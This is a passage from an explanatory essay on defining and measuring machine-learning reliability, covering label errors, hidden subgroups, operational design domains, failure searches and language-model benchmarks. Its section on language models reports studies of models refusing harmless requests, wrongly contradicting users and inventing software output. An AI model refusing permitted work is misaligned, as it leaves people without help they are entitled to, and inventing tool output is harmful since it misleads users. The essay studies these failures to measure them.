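Both kinds of cue belong to P(X), because a model trained on CC learns from CC's resizing patterns as well as from its subjects. Their presence doesn't show whether a model will fail on other data. The old and new CIFAR-10 images were practically indistinguishable, but the models failed up to three times as often on the new ones. Conversely, two datasets could be easy to tell apart by a faint pattern that no useful model relies on. Liu and He tested performance more directly. They trained a network on each of six datasets to recognise altered versions of the same image, then measured its loss on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best. Training on a mixture of all six gave the lowest average loss.

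Similar experiments work on medical images. In a study by Wachinger and colleagues, cited by Saleknia and Sabokrou, a classifier identified the source dataset of a brain scan 71.5% of the time, even though hospitals try hard to produce comparable scans. How a model might use the differences between scans is also a greater concern in medicine than in photography.

### Unlabelled subtypes in medical images

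Cases that share a label can also differ in important ways. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that the labels in medical datasets describe patients only coarsely. A scan may have the label "tumour" although doctors distinguish several types, which look different and need different treatment. Hidden stratification occurs when a dataset contains such unrecognised subsets and they affect how a model learns or performs.

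Suppose a test set contains 1,000 scans with tumours, 900 of a common type and 100 of a rare, aggressive one. The model misses 5% of the common tumours and 25% of the rare ones, for a total of 45 + 25 = 70 tumours, or 7%. The aggressive tumours are five times as likely to be missed, but the results don't show this because both types have the same label in the test set. The gap of 20 percentage points is realistic, since *Hidden Stratification* found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

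"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to look for unlabelled subtypes on which a model does poorly. In schema completion, experts add the missing subtypes to the test set's labels so that engineers can count the failures for each. This works only for subtypes that the experts think of. In error auditing, someone looks for a pattern in the model's failures, which may reveal an unlisted subtype. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images, and the failure rates of the groups are compared. This needs the least labour, but a group may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Engineers have to test any pattern found by an audit or a grouping program on fresh cases before they rely on it.

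The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes it as the reason medical imaging systems can do well on average and fail on clinically meaningful subsets. Developers can train a model to improve its worst group instead of its average, but most such methods require a group label for each case, or an approximation of one. Hospitals usually record age, sex and scanner, but *Beyond Metadata* notes that failures don't always follow the information that is easiest to obtain. A developer who reports separate failure rates for men and women, and for each scanner, may therefore still miss the group of tumours on which the model fails.

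### Disputed labels

So far the labels have been correct, if coarse. Many are neither certain nor correct, and both problems enter the distribution through P(Y|X). Let T be the true class of an image and Y the label in the dataset. Then

P(Y = y | x) = Σ P(T = t | x) · P(Y = y | T = t, x), summed over all classes t

The first factor is spread over several classes for ambiguous images, such as those of the blurred pedestrian. The second describes the annotators, including their mistakes. A dataset with one label per image records a single draw from the combined distribution, so it doesn't show which other labels an image could have received.

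For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked many people to label each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They published all the answers as CIFAR10H, which shows how people's labels for each image are distributed. For most images, people agree with the original label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these answers to give each image an uncertainty score, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The paper also found that as classifiers became more accurate, the images they still got wrong had higher scores, so a larger share of their remaining errors involved images that people also disagree about.

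When people disagree about what an image shows, a model's chance of failing on it depends on how the dataset's makers settle the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat, 40% call it a dog, and the model answers "cat". If the makers ask one person, the model fails with probability 0.40. If they take a majority vote, that probability falls to 0.32 with five voters and about 0.02 with 101. More voters make the label more predictable but not necessarily more accurate, since if the animal was a dog, a vote among 101 people would almost certainly give the wrong label.

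Engineers can also keep annotators' disagreement by using the whole distribution of answers as the label. Peterson and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers don't show human-like uncertainty, and that training on the full distributions closes this gap. This training also improved results on data increasingly unlike the training data. With these labels, the loss has to compare two sets of probabilities, so someone has to decide how far apart they can be before a prediction counts as a failure.

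### Wrong labels

Simple labeling mistakes are common even in test sets that researchers have used for years. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten popular test sets. A program first flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, not counting any mistakes the program didn't flag.

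Like the perfect spam filter that disagreed with 1% of its labels, a model that identifies every image correctly has a measured failure rate of 3% if 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong. Now suppose the model is wrong on a share e of cases, the labels are wrong on a share η, there are only two classes, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured failure rate m is

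m = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

If a model's true error rate e is 1% and the label error rate η is 3%, the measured error rate m is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Engineers who know η can calculate e as (m − η)/(1 − 2η). For an accurate model, however, a small error in η can change the result by a large factor. With a measured rate of 4%, the formula gives a true error rate of 1.1% if 3% of the labels are wrong, 1.6% if 2.5% are wrong, and 0.5% if 3.5% are wrong.

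Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a model trained on labels from the same annotators may learn their mistakes. Suppose that 3% of all emails are newsletters from a bank whose customers signed up for them, and that the annotators always mark these newsletters as spam. A filter that classifies every email correctly then has a measured failure rate of 3%, while one that makes only the annotators' mistake has a measured failure rate of zero. The second filter counts as more reliable because reliability is defined by agreement with the labels that the process produces, even though this filter blocks newsletters that customers signed up for. Systematic labelling mistakes can therefore make a worse model look better, whereas random ones make all good models look somewhat worse.

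Label errors also make it harder to show that a model rarely fails. Engineers need 30,000 cases without a failure to support a claim that a model fails on fewer than one in 10,000. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model would appear to fail on 900 of the 30,000 cases. Having experts check only those 900 is much less work than checking all 30,000, but it misses cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. To detect these, experts also need to check a random sample of the cases where the model and label agree.

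### Rankings and failure rates

These findings concern how often models fail, but the old test sets still ranked models reliably. Recht and colleagues found few changes in the order of the models on either new test set. The model that ranked first on the original ImageNet test set ranked third on the new one, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both. *Pervasive Label Errors* reports that removing or correcting the label errors it identified also left the relative rankings of models unaffected.

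Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why rankings might survive, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill s. If its chance of success on an image depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, through the cumulative normal curve Φ, then its accuracy is

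accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

For any μ and σ, more skill means higher accuracy, so a change in difficulty shifts every classifier's accuracy but not their ranking. Suppose σ is 1 in both test sets and μ rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with a skill of 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%, and one with a skill of 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%. The better classifier loses fewer points, as the better models did in the replications, although it is no less sensitive to difficulty. However, its failures increase by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the other classifier. Similarly, on ImageNet, failures rose by a factor of 1.6 for the best model and 1.3 for AlexNet. A user who cares about the number of failures could therefore be more surprised by the best model than by an old one.

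The experiments do not show that the original test sets were useless or that the new ones are better. Recht and colleagues say they are not criticising CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and there is no more reason to expect one version than the other to represent the photographs that a particular user will submit. The failure rates were also measured on image classifiers from 2018 and earlier, so they provide little evidence about the size of the gap for current models.

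The rankings might change under a different kind of shift. A single scale of difficulty assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all of them. That is plausible for ImageNet classifiers, which learned from the same images, and Recht and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. The assumption fails when models have different weaknesses. The two camera models with different failure rates in fog swapped ranks between the city and the coast, and two tumour classifiers could swap ranks between hospitals if one hospital sees more of the rare type. A benchmark that gives both types the same label would rank the classifiers correctly for its own mix of patients, but it would not show that the ranking could differ at the other hospital.

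## How do engineers describe the distribution in practice?

A hospital choosing between two tumour classifiers, or a coastal town choosing between two camera models, needs to know which conditions occur there, how often, and how each model performs in them. Engineers have several ways to find this out, but each covers only part of the joint distribution P(X,Y).

### Lists of permitted conditions

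Engineers can write the conditions down in an operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD for the camera model might cover town streets, speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour, day and night, and fog with at least 50 metres of visibility.

Such a list limits which inputs may occur, but it isn't a distribution because it gives no frequencies. The inland city and the coastal town could both fit this ODD, even though the same model fails on 0.38% of images in the city and 2.36% on the coast. The list also leaves out the labels. If the company fitted the longer lens, every condition on the list would still hold, but the model would estimate every distance at half its true value.

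Narrowing an ODD can lower the failure rate without improving the model. If the company rules out fog, the failure probability on the coast drops from 2.36% to 0.40%, but the system is then unavailable for 10% of the images. The car also has to recognise fog, and the National Academies point out that a learned model used for this will make its own mistakes. If it recognises 90% of foggy images, it lets through 100 foggy images out of every 10,000 coastal images. The camera model fails on 20 of these and on 36 of the 9,000 images without fog, which makes 56 failures in 9,100 images, or 0.62%.

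Even within its ODD, a system can encounter things the ODD does not list. The National Academies describe many applications as open worlds, where new objects, vehicles or diseases will appear. They therefore call for engineers to keep collecting data on each novelty and retraining the model to handle it.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a logical formula to show what such a description is for:

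D, S ⊨ R

This means if the assumptions D about the surroundings hold, a system built to specification S will meet requirement R. For an automatic braking system, D might include the assumption that pedestrians are visible, and R might be that the car never hits one. A learned model can violate R even when D holds, so Bennaceur and colleagues use each failure found in testing to revise the system, the requirement or the assumptions. The formula matches the strict reading of reliability, under which a model must never fail. Without a probability distribution over the conditions in D, it can't express a tolerance of one failure in 5,000 cases.

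### Documentation and legal requirements

Dataset documentation can cover what an ODD leaves out, such as the lens, the recording season, the selection rule and the instructions to annotators. It is the main written source on P(Y|X), because it can describe how the labels were produced. But its writers have to guess which details will matter. Recht and colleagues closely followed the original descriptions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to build new test sets, and every model still made more errors on the new images than on the original ones.

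Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. These duties will start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

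For aircraft and cars, Gannamaneni and colleagues mention a 2023 concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. They say such work stresses complete, good-quality data, usually with an ODD as the reference. EASA's paper was proposed guidance, and ISO published its document in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, so neither is a law.

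"Representative" can mean that a dataset covers every condition well or that it matches how often each condition occurs in use. The camera model fails on 7.0% of a test set with equal numbers of day, night and fog images, which has good coverage, and on 0.38% of a random sample from the city, which has the right frequencies. Engineers can convert one figure into the other if they have recorded the condition in each image and know how common each condition is. Without these details, a buyer who is told that the data are representative can't know which figure to expect.

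### Estimating an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often different inputs occur, which an operational design domain (ODD) does not. Dong and colleagues estimate the profile from recorded data and combine it with tests of the classifier. The Siemens problem, in which a classifier labels points in a square, illustrates the procedure.

Engineers first divide the square into cells small enough that each contains only one correct label. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they make the cells 0.004 wide. They then estimate how often points fall into each cell using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over every recorded point and adds the humps together. A cell's probability is approximately the height of this sum at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area, 0.000016.

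They then decide on each cell's correct label, draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They weight each cell's failure rate by the cell's probability and add up the results to get λ, the overall failure probability. They also combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper limit on λ.

The method's weak point is how it labels cells. A cell that contains recorded points takes their label. For an empty cell, Dong and colleagues take a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions for random points in the cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout that cell, the majority label is wrong too, and the cell counts as free of failures.

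They applied the procedure to the Siemens data and to two artificial datasets of the same kind, one relatively sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Failures on held-out test points | Estimated λ | Upper limit on λ (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The procedure assumes that the recorded data follow the operational profile. If they do, the failure rate on held-out points is already an unbiased estimate of λ. Yet all three upper limits lie below that estimate, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues take the low figure for the Siemens data as a sign that the classifier is robust. But the voting is at least as plausible an explanation, because the gap is widest for the sparse data, where more cells are likely to be empty, and narrowest for the dense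 data. An engineer with a held-out test set should use it for the overall failure rate.

Images have too many cells for this approach. Dong and colleagues therefore train a network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the density of these compressed versions instead. They pick a limited number of images at random, test the classifier on slightly altered versions of each, and weight the failure rates by the estimated densities.

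This weighting appears to count the frequencies twice. Suppose 90% of the recorded images are clear, 10% are foggy, and the two kinds take up equally large regions after compression. A random sample of the recording already has about nine clear images for every foggy one. Weighting the images by density as well makes the ratio 81 to 1, so fog counts for about 1.2% of the total instead of 10%. If the model fails most often on rare images, the estimate of λ will be too low.

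Dong and colleagues ask how, in high dimensions, engineers can learn a profile from sparse data, find the correct labels for new inputs, and know how inputs are distributed within a small region. Failures within a region may be too rare to find without extensive testing, and there are too many regions to test more than a small sample. Dong and colleagues expect these problems to be easier for self-driving cars, because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving.

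Engineers can estimate a profile from inputs alone, without correct answers, which is a great practical advantage. The coastal town could pick 1,000 images at random from its own streets and count those with fog, without measuring any distances. This would give the share of foggy images to within about 2 percentage points. Since the camera model fails on 20% of foggy images, the error in the predicted failure rate would be about 0.4 percentage points. For this purpose, a profile with three conditions is more useful than a density over compressed images.

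### Searching for weak subpopulations

Counting foggy images helps only if someone already suspects that fog matters. Slice discovery programs search test results for groups of images, called slices, on which a model does unusually badly.

Some of these programs work without a list of conditions. Spotlight groups images that the tested network represents in similar ways. DOMINO and SVM FD use the list of numbers that CLIP, the network that matches images with text, produces for each image. These two programs also describe each group in words, whereas Spotlight's users have to find the common feature by looking through the images.

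Gannamaneni and colleagues start with the description instead. They take a list of conditions that might appear in an ODD and use CLIP to label every image for each one. They then search every condition and every pair of conditions for high failure rates, applying their correction for labelling errors and discarding groups whose labels are too poor to support a conclusion.

Measuring how often the search recovers known weaknesses requires a dataset whose weak groups can be calculated exactly. The test used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities and labels for 40 attributes. The model only had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it did so for 94.4% of them. When it failed, it often reported an "artifact", perhaps because it treated a hat as the main object.

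The seven groups the program ranked highest included the six that were truly worst, all of which involved hats. The worst was women wearing hats, with a true failure rate of 69%. The estimate from CLIP's uncorrected labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was 69%, above the true rate of 51%. The 60 highest-ranked groups included every truly weak one, along with some false alarms.

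Another test of the search used artificial data with nine yes-or-no attributes, in which about 30 of the 162 possible groups were weak. The program found nearly all of the weak groups when the labels were good, and it still found most of them when the labels were poor, but with more false alarms.

The programs without a list seemed to do much worse on CelebA. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared each program's highest-ranked group with the five worst true groups. Their overlap scores, the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. But choosing a large group lowers this score. DOMINO's group contained 11,726 images, while the true group of women wearing hats contained only 2,947, so the score for that pair could not exceed 0.25. The actual score of 0.13 implies that DOMINO's group included about 57% of the women wearing hats. Spotlight's score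 implies about 58%.

The programs had therefore found many of the right images, but a user would still have had to notice the hats among thousands of other photographs. DOMINO's descriptions were too general to help. SVM FD's description mentioned hats, but not the attributes that went with them in the worst groups. The comparison also favours the program with a list, because the researchers defined the true weaknesses by the same kind of attributes as those on the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't find a weakness outside its list, whereas the other programs might.

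Language models may reduce the work of writing the list. HiBug, for example, uses a GPT-based model to assign attributes to images, and DebugAgent adds a search for weak groups. A fluent description can still fail to distinguish a weak group from the rest. "People outdoors" may be true of nearly all the failures and nearly all the successes. Engineers can check a description by counting how often it applies to each, preferably on fresh images.

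Nobody knows every true weakness on real street scenes, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100k, a collection of driving images. One group that made up 14% of the pedestrians had an estimated failure rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Hidden body parts, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of weak groups for this detector and for another model tested on a different dataset.

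The study excluded pedestrians who appeared very small, partly because neither CLIP nor people could label them well, so its results provide little evidence about distant pedestrians. The estimated failure rates also depend on checks of CLIP's labels on only 60 images per attribute.

### Changing one condition at a time

In street recordings, conditions tend to change together. Children may cross at different places and times than adults, so a high failure rate for children could be due to their size or their surroundings. In a simulator, engineers can change a pedestrian's size and keep everything else the same.

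Bennaceur and colleagues did this with a braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The system used YOLOv5s, a detection network trained on a general collection of photographs, and braked when the network detected a pedestrian with high enough confidence. In 25 baseline runs with varied pedestrians and fixed weather, detection was unreliable for both adults and children. When the researchers changed only the pedestrian's size, detection was fairly stable for adults, but the car consistently failed to brake for children.

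They then varied the distance and the crossing direction, with 15 runs for each combination of distance, direction and pedestrian type. Failures occurred at short distances, and a cluttered background may have interfered with detection in one failure involving an adult. Changing the brightness and contrast of the clothing led to at least one late stop for an adult in bright clothes, and children remained hard to detect. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the system consistently missed the children and sometimes detected the adults late.

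Five failures in five independent runs are enough to demonstrate a serious weakness, because a model with a failure rate of 55% or less would have at most about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of failing every time. Five successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 45%, at the same confidence level. Small simulated tests are therefore much better for finding conditions where a model often fails than for confirming that it is reliable.

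Searches for failures don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary driving. Bennaceur and colleagues' scenario generator combines people, surroundings and behaviour according to a set of rules, and favours combinations that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. The share of failures will therefore be far higher in its scenarios than on a typical drive. Tests that change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when certain conditions combine.

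The researchers used their findings to choose repairs. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced collisions in the previously failing scenes from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and the car also stopped every time in 50% fog. Training on only 50 examples of failures made little difference. Without retraining, a rule that made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). If the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence.

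A larger network was more accurate but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the researchers attribute late braking at short distances to this delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

The 1,000 training examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the improvement may not carry over to real streets. The National Academies call this kind of mismatch sim-to-real shift. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim to have found every kind of failure. They also involved no real stakeholders, so the researchers themselves decided that 50% fog belonged in the operational design domain (ODD).

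### Comparing new cases with the training data

A system can also check each new case while it is running. In *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) score a prediction by its distance from the training data. The score, called relative reliability, is 1 at a training case and falls exponentially with distance. Engineers choose the distance at which it reaches 0.2. If they choose 0.18, for example, the score reaches 0.5 at about 0.08. In the researchers' tests, the system rejected predictions with scores below 0.5.

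The score isn't the probability that the model is right. A model can be wrong about its own training cases, even though their score is 1. Any answer about a blurred figure that could be a child or an adult will also often be wrong, even if the figure closely resembles many training images.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the highest fuel temperature in a simulated nuclear reactor when a coolant pump slows down. An error of more than 10°C counted as a failure. The pump slowed to between 51.6% and 100% of its normal speed in the training scenarios, and to between 0% and 38.7% in the new ones.

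| | Familiar scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among all predictions | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Failures among accepted predictions | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Share of all predictions rejected | 25.8% | 50.0% |
| Share of correct predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

The check removed most failures in both settings, but in the new scenarios it also rejected more than a third of the correct predictions. The model failed only slightly more often in the new scenarios than in the familiar ones, but the check rejected twice as large a share of its predictions. Distance from the training data is a sign that the model lacks evidence, but its prediction may still be correct.

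The results are probably better than they would be for images. The researchers deliberately used a poor model, so there were many failures to catch, and each case consisted of only three numbers: two inputs and the temperature. Because the stored data included the correct temperatures, the check could also reject a prediction that differed from the temperatures recorded under similar conditions. Chen and colleagues say they still have to test the method on data with more dimensions.

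Choosing how to measure the distance between images is difficult. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without changing the scene. Engineers can compare a network's internal representations instead, but the National Academies warn that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A new type of object may differ from familiar ones in a feature the network ignores. An image from the longer lens would also pass a check on the inputs.

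### What each method covers

| Method | Frequencies | Labels | Unknown conditions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | None | None | Misses them | Expert time |
| Dataset documentation | Sometimes | How they came about | Misses what nobody recorded | Careful records during collection |
| Estimated profile | Yes | One per cell at most | Includes only what the recordings contain | Many recorded inputs |
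| Search with a list of conditions | Those of the test set | Needed to count failures | Misses them | Labelled test set and checks on the conditions |
| Search without a list | Those of the test set | Needed to count failures | Can find some | Labelled test set and people to interpret the groups |
| Changed conditions in a simulator | None | Known exactly | Misses what nobody simulates | Building realistic scenes |
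| Distance from training data | None | Can compare predictions with stored labels | Flags some | Rejected correct predictions |

The methods are more useful together. Before selling the camera model to the coastal town, the company could use its documentation to check that the lens and the selection rule are unchanged. It could then search its test results for weak conditions, simulate those that are too rare in the recordings, and count how often each occurs in unlabelled coastal images. These steps would give a predicted failure rate for the town and show which conditions contribute most to it.

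The prediction would still depend on the assumption that images relate to distances in the same way in both places. The company can't check this with unlabelled images, so it needs correct distances for some coastal images. Labelling 1,000 random ones at 10 seconds each would take less than three hours, and would be enough to measure a failure rate of 2.36% to within about one percentage point.

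## Does the definition apply to language models and agents?

The camera model learned from one recording process, each image came with one measured distance, and the model's predictions could not change its test images. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, only partly meets these conditions. An agent, a language model that can also act by searching the web, running code or editing a database, meets them even less.

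### Several stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and the training program strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

Each stage of a language model's training has its own distribution, and reinforcement learning has no labels in the usual sense. Engineers can still count a response as a failure if its score falls below a threshold. But the model generates the responses that are scored, so the data change as it learns.

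Combining the stages into one mixture would give a single training distribution, but someone would have to choose the weights. Weighting by the amount of text would give fine-tuning almost no weight, although it shapes much of what users see. The same problem arises within fine-tuning. The research institute Ai2 fine-tuned its model Tülu 3 on about 940,000 examples, of which only 220, or 0.02%, taught the model who made it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu 3 sometimes claims that other companies' models also come from Ai2. Even if Tülu 3 failed on every question about a model's origin, its failure probability on the fine-tuning distribution would rise by only about 0.0002.

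### The next token as a label

In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave that token a probability q, the usual loss is

ℓ = −ln q

With a failure threshold of δ = 0.69, the model fails whenever it gave the actual next token a probability below one half.

Such failures have little to do with the errors that matter to users. Suppose a story introduces a character, and ten names are equally likely. A perfect model gives each name a probability of 0.1, so its loss is 2.3 and it fails every time, although any name would suit the story. Suppose also that 90% of the texts that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact. A perfect model gives the false statement a probability of 0.9 and fails only on the 10% of texts that state the truth, while a model that always favoured the truth would fail on the other 90%.

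Averaging the loss over a whole text doesn't solve the problem. If a medical answer has 200 tokens, with a loss of 5 on the token that states the dose and 0.1 on each of the others, the average is only 0.12. It is more useful to treat the whole response as one prediction and ask whether it is acceptable.

### Behaviour in the wrong context

Developers assemble the data for the stages after pretraining from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Murray and colleagues show that a dataset can also teach an accidental link between the behaviour and some feature of the prompt. For example, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, and 85% of these uses are in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 later answered some formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested.

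In another chunk, about 250 examples teach the model to reject false claims about inventions. One prompt asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of data. Removing the examples of false inventions, or adding examples of true ones, made the models less likely to deny true inventions, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

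Whether the model's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod counts against its reliability depends on which stage of training supplies the reference distribution. All 250 training examples contain a false claim, so a model that always denies the claim agrees with every label. The model is therefore reliable on the distribution that produced those examples, and its mistake about Franklin is a failure of robustness. More examples of the same kind would make the mistake more likely. The mistake does count against reliability if the reference is the pretraining text, which presumably credits Franklin with the invention.

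Agreement with the labels can cause errors. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 65% of the responses use sympy, a software package the model can't run. Tülu 3 learned to imitate these responses and make up the software's output. In that dataset, 23% of the prompts contain commands from LaTeX, a typesetting language, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. When the researchers added LaTeX to test problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

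For models whose training data are secret, Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF. It starts from a written description of an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request, and a list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model writes about 360 prompts, each with up to five of these features. The model under test responds, and a third model scores each response from 0 to 100, where a score above 70 means a clear failure. The program stores the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a a weight:

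w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the stored prompts j that have feature a

Here sⱼ is the score of prompt j. The program then favours features with high weights when it generates the next batch, and repeats this for up to about 20 rounds. The researchers ran about 15 such searches in parallel and kept 75 prompts for each model and behaviour. The table gives the percentage of these prompts on which the model clearly misbehaved.

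| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
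| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

A value of 100 means that the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, perhaps among millions that it would have answered, so these values are not failure rates in ordinary use. The search also adapted to each model, so every cell in the table refers to a different distribution of prompts. A low value may mean that the model rarely misbehaves in this way or that the search missed the prompts on which it does.

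The failures were repeatable, however. The researchers reworded 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to each version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, except for unneeded mathematics. Some failures still depended on small details of wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but never to "2+5=7?". It also answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its failure probability therefore depends on how users phrase the question, even for a single sum.

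The input distribution also depends on text that users don't see. Anthropic publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, for its Claude models. Including these prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. A buyer who uses the same model without the prompts therefore gives it a different input distribution.

The evidence about causes is weaker for the commercial models, because outsiders can't search or change their training data. For Tülu 3, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the accidental habits and weakened others, but didn't remove them. The study covers only single responses, so it provides no evidence about how these habits develop over a conversation.

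### Questions with more than one right answer

Many requests, such as one for a summary or a computer program, have countless acceptable responses. A single reference answer can't define failure for them. If A(x) is the set of acceptable responses to the prompt x, the model fails when

f(x) ∉ A(x)

The rest of the definition is unchanged, but someone now has to decide what belongs in A(x). This is difficult even for short answers, since a program that compares text may reject "five" when the answer key has "5".

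In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 popular tests of language and image understanding. They call a model reliable on a category of tasks if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions correctly. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

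| Test | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, simple arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd, what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Image datasets have label errors too, but in language model benchmarks these errors also concealed real model failures, so developers had little reason to investigate those failures. Researchers had come to regard a test as finished once models reached about 95%, and they attributed the remaining errors to bad questions. On GSM8K, about half of the remaining errors were real failures.

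The cleaned tests also revealed weak subpopulations that few people would have thought to list. In one problem, a school needs six-seat buses for 4,422 pupils. The exact answer is 737, but a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up to 738. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first one more than 85% of the time.

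All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The small size of the tests still limits what they can show. OpenAI's o1, in its strongest setting, made no errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions. By the zero-failure formula, that supports a claim that its failure rate is at most about 1.1%, and only on questions like those in SVAMP. The cleaning also missed any question with a wrong answer key if every model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

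### Small changes in wording

To calculate a failure probability for programming requests, engineers would need to know how often users choose each possible wording. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure a distance instead. They ask how far ordinary variation in wording, as opposed to a deliberate attack, can move from the original description t before the model fails:

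Δ(t) = min { distance(x, t) : the model fails on description x }

Researchers took the descriptions of 900 Java programming tasks and replaced words with others that a statistical model of word use places near them, which gave an average of 236 new descriptions per task. They tried these in order of similarity to the original and stopped when the code-writing model produced a program that behaved differently from the one it had written for the original wording.

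On average, this happened after two or three words had been replaced by their second or third nearest neighbours. The descriptions averaged 17 words for textbook tasks and 25 for real ones. It took less change when tasks were more complex or involved advanced topics such as multi-threading, in which a program does several things at once.

The result overstates the models' sensitivity, because some replacements changed the meaning. One of the new descriptions reads "Publish a Java program to replace one specified portrayed made another character", and responding to it with a different program is not an error. The new program is also compared with the model's own first program, so if the first was faulty and the new wording led to a correct one, the correction counts as a failure. Paul and colleagues did find cases where the program after the change was closer to the reference solution. They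 also tested old models, including Codex and Gemini Pro 1.0.

Failures can be rare even when the nearest one is a short distance away, since users might never type that wording. The searches took about 14 or 15 queries per task, which is a rough clue to how common failures are. If every rewording had the same independent chance of changing the program's behaviour, that chance would be about 7%. To estimate the probability of failure, engineers would have to use a sample of what programmers actually write instead of artificial rewordings, and check whether each program does the task.

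### How an agent changes its own inputs

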